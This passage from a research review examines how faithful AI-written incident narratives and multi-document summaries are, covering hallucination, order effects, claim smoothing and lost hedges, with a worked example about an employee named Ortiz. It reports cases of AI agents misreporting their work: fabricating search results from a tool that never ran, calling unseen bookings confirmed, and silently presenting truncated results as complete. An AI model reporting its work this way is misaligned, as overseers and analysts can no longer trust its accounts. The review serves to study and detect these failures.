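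The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people reason much better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman's data partly support this. When they asked how many of 100 men in a health survey had each characteristic, the error rate fell from about two thirds to about a quarter. Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori suggested in 2008 that people may instead be judging how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Linda's description supports the claim that she is a feminist, even though she is less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If they are right, readers could be good at noticing which story the records best support and still be wrong about how probable that story is.

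### Ease of reading

Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. It differs from coherence, because a smoothly written paragraph can contradict itself and a list of cryptic log lines can fit together. Pennington and Hastie's order experiment does not fully separate the two, since sentences in story order are both easier to turn into a story and easier to listen to.

An experimenter has to keep the content the same to isolate the effect of fluency. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or harder to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh compared rhyming proverbs with reworded versions that did not rhyme, and people rated the rhyming ones as more accurate. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers told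 people to separate a proverb's claim from its poetic quality.

Many more studies have found that people believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined the results of about 50 of them in 2010 and found a moderate effect. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it may also make people think they have heard it from several sources, so these studies isolate the effect of fluency less well than studies of color or rhyme. An incident report often makes the same claim in its summary, timeline and recommendations, and either effect could make readers more likely to believe it.

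The evidence that fluency alone increases belief is therefore real but limited. The experiments that best isolated fluency found small effects, and they used trivia and proverbs that people knew little about. Story structure has much larger effects, so analysts have more reason to worry about a story that hides a missing record than about good prose.

### The case for narrative reasoning

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that stories are often a sensible way to reason, because many decisions involve radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities.

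Johnson and colleagues give the example of a burglar deciding whether to break into a house. Suppose the burglar puts the chance of being caught at 0.2, values that outcome at −8 and values success at 3. The expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8, so under classical decision theory the burglar should break in. Johnson and colleagues object that a real burglar has no way to obtain these numbers. According to their theory, people adopt a narrative that explains the available facts, use it to imagine what each choice would lead to, and choose according to how they feel about the imagined results. Narratives also let people share their reasoning and coordinate what they do.

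Incident response involves some of this uncertainty. Attackers change their methods, the true explanation may be one nobody has considered, and a manager may have to disconnect a server within minutes. A story can guide a search when a formula would lack the inputs it needs. Analysts who waited for a probability for every link in the story before acting would respond to very few incidents in time.

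The defense is weaker for claims about what has already happened. A log records the time, so it is not radically uncertain whether the 2.1 GB left laptop L14 before or after the sign-in. Johnson and colleagues also describe people who adopt a narrative because it feels "right" as an explanation of the data. That feeling can be useful to someone who has seen the data, but a person who has seen only the finished story cannot independently tell whether it explains the records or leaves them out.

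Griffin takes a position between these two views. She accepts that stories are unavoidable in court and sometimes useful, but argues that jurors do not reach verdicts through stories alone. Trials also include cross-examination, which tests individual claims. She worries that a familiar kind of story can override doubts that are better supported by the evidence. Incident review could similarly use a narrative for orientation and separately test the claims on which an action depends.

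### From jurors to analysts

Pennington and Hastie proposed their model for physicians, engineers and military officers as well as jurors, but expected each profession to organize evidence by its own causal rules. They acknowledge in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that most of their research concerned criminal trials and that a few mock jurors did not follow the whole process.

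The same paper includes a pilot study of four trial judges. Like jurors, the judges summarized the evidence as stories, but they spent much more time on the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. In routine cases they took a shortcut, matching the story to earlier cases they remembered, such as "a typical barroom brawl". Four judges are too few to establish anything, but experienced analysts may well share both the judges' care with evidence and their shortcut. They know that a threat intelligence verdict can be stale, and they also recognize "typical phishing" within seconds.

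Training does not remove the basic errors, even when experts make judgments in their own field. Most of the internists Tversky and Kahneman tested judged a combination of symptoms more likely than one of those symptoms alone. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses changed with the order in which they saw laboratory results and examination findings.

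Jurors and analysts also have different tasks. Unlike jurors, who cannot collect evidence, an analyst can run another query and may later learn whether the conclusion was right, which should make analysts harder to mislead. But jurors hear two opposing sides and build the story themselves, while an analyst who reads an AI-written incident summary gets one side, already arranged as a story. The jury experiments therefore give good reason to expect some effect on analysts, but estimating its size requires studies of working security analysts.

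### Attempts at a remedy

One of the simplest remedies for overconfidence is to ask people for reasons against their own answer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people questions with two possible answers and had some of them list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, listing only supporting reasons made no difference, which showed that the improvement came from the reasons against. The questions tested general knowledge, so the method might work less well for someone who lacks the records needed to find an objection.

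Intelligence agencies have promoted a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, scores each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Applied to the Ortiz records, it gives this matrix:

| Record | The attack as narrated | Travel, a backup and a script |
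|---|---|---|
| A: suspicious email, 08:40 | Consistent | Consistent |
| B: sign-in from a new country, 09:02 | Consistent | Consistent |
| C: encoded PowerShell on L14, 09:05 | Consistent | Consistent |
| D: L14 sends 2.1 GB, 08:55 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| E: L14 belongs to another employee | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The method works well here because it draws attention to the two records that the narrative gets wrong and shows that the first three, which make the attack sound convincing, do not count against either explanation. But if L14 had belonged to Ortiz and the transfer had taken place at 09:10, every cell would be "consistent" and the matrix would show a tie, even though travel and backups are far more common than intrusions. For most alerts in a SOC, some hypotheses are much more probable than others at the outset, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) explain in *The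 "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem in such cases.

Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with a known statistical answer. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports on the same experiment, so it is not a separate trial. In that paper's analysis, the ACH group was better at assessing which information was useful but somewhat worse at estimating the probabilities.

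Karvetski and Mandel ran a separate experiment with evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to what a SOC has (*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, 2020). People who used ACH did no better than those who used no technique. In an earlier, smaller trial by Paul Lehner and colleagues in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience in analysis.

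These trials mostly measured how well people estimate probabilities. An analyst might use a matrix for something simpler, such as noticing that one record contradicts the story, and the trials do not rule out that benefit. Their results are still good reason for a SOC not to assume that a completed matrix makes the conclusion right.

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, but analysts who have all read the same AI-written narrative are likely to share some of its mistakes. A SOC that wanted this benefit would need at least some analysts to judge the records before reading the narrative.

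## Faithfulness when many documents are summarized

A persuasive incident narrative does little harm if it matches the records. Researchers have measured how often AI-written summaries depart from their sources, mostly using news articles, conversations and medical trials rather than logs. The task is still similar to that of a SOC's AI system, which also has to turn many documents into one text.

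### Faithfulness, truth, completeness and fluency

A text is faithful if it agrees with the sources its writer used, even if those sources are wrong. Suppose the firewall's clock in the Ortiz case ran twenty minutes slow, so that laptop L14 really sent its 2.1 GB at 09:15. The sentence "L14 sent 2.1 GB at 08:55" would then be false but still faithful to the firewall record. The sentence "Ortiz clicked a phishing link" would be unfaithful even if it were true, because none of the five records contains a click. An analyst who compares the narrative with the records can catch the unsupported click but not the wrong time.

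A faithful text can also be incomplete. An account that mentions only the sign-in from a new country agrees with the records but omits most of them. Fluency is separate from both faithfulness and completeness. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinctions by instructing an AI judge to assess how faithfully a claim compresses the evidence and to ignore whether the claim is well written, complete or true by outside standards.

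Researchers usually call unfaithful content hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, as the words "and then" do in the Ortiz narrative. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain, such as the click. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in over 30 percent of the AI summaries they studied in 2020, according to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026). They also found that ROUGE, a standard score for how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, did not track faithfulness.

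*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, divides errors more finely, into eight kinds. The table gives an example of each for the Ortiz records.

| Kind of error | Example | In the Ortiz narrative? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The command ran on laptop L41 | No |
| Number | L14 sent 21 GB | No |
| Relation | L14 is Ortiz's laptop | Yes |
| Logical inversion | The sign-in failed | No |
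| Event | L14 downloaded 2.1 GB | No |
| Time | The transfer came after the command | Yes |
| Cause | The phishing email led to the sign-in | Yes |
| Fabricated event | Ortiz clicked the link | Yes |

The narrative gets the name and the number right, so an analyst who spot-checks only those will find nothing wrong.

### What several sources add

Someone who summarizes one document mainly has to decide what to keep. With several documents, the writer also has to work out which passages are about the same thing and how much weight each deserves.

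Documents can seem to agree when they repeat a single source. Ten news articles may all rely on one agency report, and a SIEM alert may only repeat an endpoint alert. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires a good synthesis of research to distinguish consensus from repetition, and independent evidence from repeated citation of one original result.

Sources also use different names for the same thing. An employee might appear as a username in the sign-in log, an email address at the gateway and a staff number in the asset inventory. A summarizer that fails to link these identifiers describes one person as three, and one that links records too readily can merge two employees who share a surname.

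Dates can conflict for harmless reasons. One article may give the day of an event and another the day of publication, and a log entry may record both when an event happened and when the entry reached the SIEM. The writer has to find out what each date refers to before deciding whether the sources disagree.

The last difficulty is weighing. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, express it as a weighted average. If z₁ to zₙ are the positions of n sources, such as how favorable each review of a film is, and α₁ to αₙ are their weights, the summary should convey about

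z = (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ) ÷ n

If most critics disliked a film, a summary of their reviews should sound negative, even if one critic loved it. Combining sources this way works for opinions and for the effects of medical treatments, but not for every fact in an incident. If one tool logs a transfer at 08:55 and another logs it at 09:15, the average of 09:05 matches neither log.

### Content without a source

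Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, needed to know exactly what each document contained so that they could measure unsupported content automatically. They used two existing collections, one of news articles and one of conversations, each with 500 artificial documents of about 750 words. The collections' creators had generated the documents from lists of short "insights", so they knew which insights each document contained.

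Belem and colleagues grouped the documents into sets of 2 to 10 and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to list what each set contained about a given subtopic. Another model compared every bullet point with the insights on that subtopic. On average, 20 to 45 percent of the content in news summaries matched no insight, depending on the summarizing model and the size of the set. For conversations, the range was 52 to 75 percent.

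Little of the content that Belem and colleagues call hallucinated was invented. They read more than 700 bullet points themselves and found that most of the errors were points that were off topic, redundant or too general to be useful. In the news summaries, fabrications made up 0 to 9 percent of each model's errors. Distortions, such as one person's opinion reported as a general claim, made up 9 to 37 percent. If 30 percent of bullet points are errors and a fifth of those distort a source, 6 percent of all bullet points distort a source. That rough figure is a better guide to the danger than 75 percent, although a long incident report could still contain several distortions.

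In a second version of the task, Belem and colleagues asked only for information that at least two documents shared. The summaries became shorter, but the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the news summaries, around 60 percent of errors were insights that only one document contained. A careful analyst might similarly ask an AI system for only the findings that several tools confirm, and the system might still return some that come from a single tool.

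Errors were more common late in the lists. The first few bullet points were an exception, because models often began with vague remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with one or two "takeaway" points.

Belem and colleagues then asked about subtopics that were related to the documents but absent from them, and told the models to answer "No insights found" when this happened. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79 percent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 percent. The lowest rate was 29 percent, from Llama 3.1 70B on news. The models made this mistake more often when they had more documents. The same situation arises when an analyst asks an AI system how an attacker got in and no record bears on the question.

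All five models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The documents also contained no contradictions, which made the task easier than a real investigation.

### The balance of the sources

A summary can consist entirely of supported statements and still misrepresent the sources as a whole. DeYoung and colleagues tested for this with reviews of about 9,000 films and with about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical trials. For each film, they used a separate model to score how positive the AI-written summary sounded, then compared that score with the share of critics who liked the film.

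The scores of human-written summaries correlated at 0.84 with the critics' verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the AI models did worse, at 0.44 to 0.79, but GPT-4 reached 0.90. DeYoung and colleagues then took films with mixed reviews and removed a growing share of either the positive or the negative reviews. GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. Most models' summaries changed little until the balance of reviews had shifted a lot, then switched from one verdict to the other.

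GPT-4's drop may be because its training data included the original summaries of these films, which would help only while the reviews were unaltered. An AI system writing about a new incident would not have seen a summary of it in training, though it may have learned how similar incidents usually end.

For the medical reviews, DeYoung and colleagues removed trials so that the combined result changed from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result only 53 percent of the time. Some of the apparent failures may be errors by the classifier that read the summaries, since it matched the true result for only 69 percent of the summaries written by experts.

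The models also received the same sources in different orders, which should not have affected the summaries. But the summaries of films became more or less favorable depending on the order, and some medical summaries reported a significant effect in one order but not in another. GPT-4's summaries varied less than those of most other models.

Their remedy was to generate several varied summaries and keep the one closest to the expected balance, or to publish nothing if none came close. This raised the correlation of one older model from 0.78 to 0.88. The method requires a separate estimate of the right answer. A SOC may have one for the number of failed sign-ins, but rarely for the story of an attack.

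### Order and position

Order still mattered in some newer models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, to Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders. The model's "neutral" overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest. Position explained 4 to 7 percent of the variation in similarity and did not significantly change the factual consistency score. Order can therefore shift a summary's emphasis without adding a false sentence, and someone who checks each sentence separately would not notice.

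When sources conflict, their order can also change the conclusion. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models biomedical questions with pairs of conflicting documents. Swapping the order of the two documents changed 11 to 25 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found almost no effect of order on news summaries by Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. That experiment measured shared wording, on which Ma also found no significant effect, so the two results are compatible. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that order affected non-reasoning models more than reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A SOC could easily test its own system by shuffling the records, generating the narrative again and looking for claims that change.

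Summaries of long inputs can also neglect material in the middle. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, so they could measure faithfulness separately from how much of each document the summary used. With models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, sentences about the first documents were generally the most faithful. In many tests, faithfulness fell for the middle documents and rose again for the last ones. Moving the most important documents to the middle made the summaries less faithful.

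This weakness may not apply to every task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle when Claude looked up drug data by exact identifiers, even when its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was 97.5 percent full. A request for every record about L14 is a similar lookup. To write a narrative, however, a model has to decide for itself which records matter, which is closer to the task Wan and colleagues studied.

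Faithfulness can also decline as the output gets longer. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarize Wikipedia articles. They split each summary into small factual claims, scored how well the article supported each one, and divided the summary into five equal parts. In long summaries of their longest articles, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Two other models declined similarly, but Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. Human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so the decline is not inherent to summaries.

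Yang and colleagues suggest a cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next word. Near the end of a long summary, Llama gave much more weight to its own earlier sentences, while Mistral's weights hardly changed. The explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. If it is right, an error early in a narrative could affect the later parts. When a report opens with the core story and continues with a full list of steps, analysts might therefore need to check the list more closely than the story.

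One common way to handle long inputs is to summarize them piece by piece and then merge the summaries, much as LEGION's coordinator merges reports from specialist agents. Yang and colleagues found that this method nearly removed the late decline, but Wan and colleagues found that it made summaries less faithful. The two teams used different models and documents, so a SOC can't tell from either result what to expect from its own system.

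### The newsroom test

Journalists, like incident responders, often need an account based on many documents of different kinds. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. They gave each tool 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

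Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. A few answers contained made-up quotations, but most errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. The tools described articles as "written for a general audience" without evidence in the text. They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok.

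A SOC analyst might read in a narrative that a domain is malicious, but if the narrative doesn't name the threat intelligence service behind that verdict, the analyst could not judge how reliable or how old the verdict is. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check interpretations as carefully as names and dates, because errors of interpretation sound plausible and fit the expected story.

A single researcher assessed forty answers on one topic, which is enough to identify kinds of error but not to estimate their rates. NotebookLM's better result may come from its citations, as Hagar and colleagues believe, but the tools also differed in their models and in how they searched the documents. All three tools were versions from the summer of 2025.

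### Current models

The most useful recent measurement comes from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). It uses Cochrane reviews, as DeYoung and colleagues did, but sets a harder task. The paper turns more than 9,000 reviews into questions. AI agents must find the relevant studies on the web and write a conclusion, while a filter blocks the Cochrane review itself. Another model then splits each conclusion into small facts and compares them with the review.

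Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. If an agent states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the experts' conclusions that the agent's answer covers. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

In the main test, the best F1 among systems from 2025 was 0.337. Depending on the system, 45 to 84 percent of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 0.411, a clear improvement, but the experts' own conclusions score 0.95 under the same method.

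An agent can score low without being unfaithful. It may have missed a study or reached a defensible conclusion that differs from the Cochrane review's. The two physicians who checked the scoring agreed on only 69 percent of the precision labels. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. In 18, the agent had the sources but combined them badly, for example by giving an effect size that no source contained or by overstating the certainty of the evidence. Only 6 involved poor searches or poor choices of source.

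OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, could retrieve the Cochrane reviews, but 51 percent of its conclusions still contained at least one fact that contradicted the relevant review.

Summaries of a single document are more reliable, but more advanced models are not always more faithful. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, tested models on more than 7,700 articles shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Its detector flagged hallucinations in 13.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries and in more than 10 percent of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. These models are now about a year old, and the figures depend on the detector's accuracy.

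### Is summarization solved?

Some researchers consider summarization largely solved. In 2023 Pu and colleagues found that people preferred summaries by language models to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Other studies found that AI news summaries were about as good as those by professional freelancers, or that they contained fewer hallucinations than human-written ones.

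Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reply that an overall preference mixes content with style. They compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from sets of news articles to European Union law. Raters who did not know who or what had written each summary scored it from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

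Those differences are small, but their direction is unhelpful to anyone who judges an account's accuracy by its coherence. In the overall rankings, people placed the human-written summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. This conflicts with the earlier preference studies, perhaps because raters who have just scored faithfulness and informativeness give those qualities more weight.

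The comparison may also set too high a standard for a SOC. Many of the human-written summaries came from professionals or subject experts, while SOC analysts' reports vary in quality. An AI system could do worse than a careful writer and still improve on the reports a SOC has now.

Liu and colleagues also dispute the finding that humans hallucinate more. Earlier studies counted anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even correct background that the writer had added. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge, the human-written summaries scored higher than the AI ones. This test is fair for popular science, where readers benefit from a true explanation that the original article lacked, but poor for incident narratives. Outside knowledge can confirm that phishing often leads to stolen passwords, but not that Ortiz clicked the link.

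## Omissions and lost uncertainty

The Ortiz narrative fills a gap with an invented click. Even with the click deleted, readers would not know whether anyone had looked for one or could have found one.

### Four kinds of gap

"There is no evidence that Ortiz clicked the link" could describe any of four situations: someone searched and found nothing, nobody searched, no log exists to search, or the investigation found something relevant that the writer left out. Each situation needs its own wording. In the table, only the row about the missing log matches the actual Ortiz records, and the other rows are hypothetical.

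| Situation | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A search found nothing | "The gateway logs clicks. We searched its log from 08:40 to 09:02 and found none by Ortiz." |
| Nobody searched | "The gateway logs clicks, but we have not searched its log." |
| No log exists | "The gateway does not log clicks, so its records cannot show whether Ortiz clicked." |
| The writer left out a finding | "Ortiz told us by phone that she deleted the message unopened." |

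An empty search result, a gateway that doesn't log clicks, and a search nobody has run differ as evidence. Suppose a gateway logs 95 percent of clicks. If Ortiz clicked, a search has a 5 percent chance of finding nothing, and if she didn't, it is certain to find nothing. An empty result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the odds that she clicked from 1:1 to 1:20. If the gateway logs no clicks, an empty result leaves the odds unchanged. The odds are also unchanged if nobody has searched, but an analyst can change them with one query.

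An AI system may receive no sign that its data is incomplete or unsuitable. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) studied an AI agent's use of 15 biological databases. They looked for silent failures, in which a query appears to succeed but returns an incomplete or unsuitable result without warning. For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then call them "the records", implying that none are missing.

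Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures, most often missing data or fields. At least 77 arose in a database's programming interface or in the code that connected it to the agent, before the agent interpreted anything. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might be cut short. The researchers tested faults they already suspected, so their count is not a general failure rate. But security tools have similar limits. The investigator that Eilertsen and colleagues built kept at most five rows from each query. An accurate statement that a search found nothing therefore needs to include the log searched, the period covered and the limits applied.

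An agent can also report a search that never took place. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) includes a case in which an agent returned what looked like web search results although its search tool had never run. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights described a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see it, then added the flights to a calendar as confirmed. These are single cases, but they are a good reason to take the list of searches from the tools' logs instead of the narrative.

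Findings can be lost between agents too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,430 recorded runs in which agents mishandled evidence or tool output. In 300 of them, an agent ignored a relevant result that was available or did not pass it to the other agents that needed it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, sets a useful standard for reporting failed searches. If an essential tool fails, the agent passes if it reports the failure and says it cannot produce a reliable result, or if it labels the unverifiable parts of its output. It does not pass if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

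### Smoothing

An account can mention every search and still overstate what the searches found. Tiasa Singha Roy, Manya Wadhwa and Greg Durrett call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, published in October 2026. A smoothed claim meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
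3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the full body of evidence warrants.

The "confirmed" attacker host in the university SOC's report fits this definition. Seventeen scanning engines flagged the domain, which is some support, but 78 did not. The invented click doesn't fit the definition because no record supports any part of that claim.

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing with SmoothScore, a series of language model calls. The first step extracts a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges. For each conclusion, a support agent reads every document the report cites and collects passages that support the conclusion. A skeptic agent reads the same documents for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies it.

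The next step groups the passages by topic, which the paper calls an aspect, regardless of which agent found them. For the flagged domain, one aspect might be the engines' verdicts and another the domain's age. The 17 detections would then appear next to the 78 engines that did not flag the domain. A judge model weighs the evidence in each group and finds the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful.

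| Score | Smallest repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat but keep the conclusion |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the degree of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge also considers the claim's wording. One counterexample disproves a claim that something always happens, but not a claim that it can happen. In an incident report, a single record could disprove "no other laptop was affected", while "the attacker may have used L14" would still hold despite considerable contrary evidence.

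The paper tests seven AI research systems on four sets of questions that require evidence from many sources. On every set, at least 22 percent of each system's claims scored 3 or higher. Mean scores ranged from 1.66 for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set to 3.27 for Gemini Deep Research on another. The table shows the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or higher | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
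|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Unknown |

Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of them. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leave little room for a study's limitations. The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because their search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much the models read without opening a page.

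QUEST smoothed more than Luna even though it opened most of the pages it cited. It received only extracts, which another model had selected to suit the purpose of each visit. A coordinator that works from specialist agents' summaries similarly sees only what those agents included.

To find out what reduces smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again with the full text of the documents cited the first time, with new instructions, or with both. The instructions were to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish. With both changes, the share of claims scoring 3 or higher fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. LEGION's coordinator has neither the full records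 nor such instructions.

Two of the paper's authors checked the scoring by rating 73 claims themselves, without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score to 58 percent of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96 percent. The judge model, GPT-5, agreed with one of the authors almost as often, giving the same score to 56 percent and coming within one point on 93 percent. But when the judge gave a claim 3 or higher, that author also did so only 62 percent of the time, so the percentages in the table may be too high.

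Two other judge models gave higher scores than GPT-5 did but ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the differences between systems are more trustworthy than the exact rates. Nobody has reported comparable scores for incident narratives.

### How a smoothed claim passes a citation check

A citation check usually tests whether a cited source supports a claim, and a smoothed claim has some support by definition. One of Luna's reports concluded that an approach to image models looked more promising than its main rival. It cited a paper on Emu3, a model that uses the favored approach and beat a rival model, SDXL, in human ratings. A checker could stop there and pass the claim, but a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on another test, and other cited papers reported better results for the rival approach or for hybrids. The judge gave the claim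 a 4.

A claim that combines several findings can also lack support even when each finding is correctly cited. In the Ortiz case, accurate citations for the sign-in and the PowerShell command would not show that the same person did both.

SmoothScore's skeptic agent reads only the documents that the report cites. If the Ortiz narrative did not cite the asset inventory, the agent would miss that L14 belongs to someone else. A SOC using the method would do better to run it on every record the investigation retrieved, though it would still miss evidence in logs that nobody had searched.

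### Broader conclusions from a single source

A model can overstate its evidence even when summarizing a single document. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes that broaden a finding: replacing a statement about a particular group or number with a general one, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. In a SOC, "17 of 95 engines flagged the domain" might become "the domain is malicious" and then "block the domain".

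DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries that experts had written for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

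The study tested models from 2023 to early 2025. It counted a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as a broader conclusion, even when readers would understand both the same way. Some of the broader conclusions may also have been true, since the study compared summaries only with their sources.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The instructions that Singha Roy and colleagues used may have worked better because they named the details to preserve, though the two studies used different models and measures. For a SOC, "give the number of engines that flagged the domain" is probably a better instruction than "be accurate".

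### Losses from one summary to the next

A detail that one summary drops is lost to the next. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this in an experiment modeled on the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction. Each chain continued for 100 relays, and they ran 100 chains.

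The article contained 26 tracked elements, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. On average, about nine survived, and the text shrank to around 50 words. A final request to rewrite the message for a human reader did not restore the lost details.

A hundred relays is far more than any incident pipeline uses. LEGION's team design has two layers of summary between the records and the report, and a version for executives would add a third. The loss in the first few steps is therefore what matters for a SOC. Ghafouri and Ferrara report this loss as a half-life, the number of relays after which an element has a 50 percent chance of still being present.

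- Hedges and the claims attributed to people had a half-life of one relay.
- Quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of one to three relays.
- Vote counts, dates and people's names had half-lives of 7 to 57 relays.
- The name of the city survived in every run.

About two thirds of the elements were gone by relay 20. The early loss of hedges is the most worrying result for a SOC, because it could happen in a single summary. But the article contained only two hedges, one of them a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". The instruction to share the important parts also encouraged the model to leave things out. The experiment shows that hedges can disappear quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they would in a real investigation.

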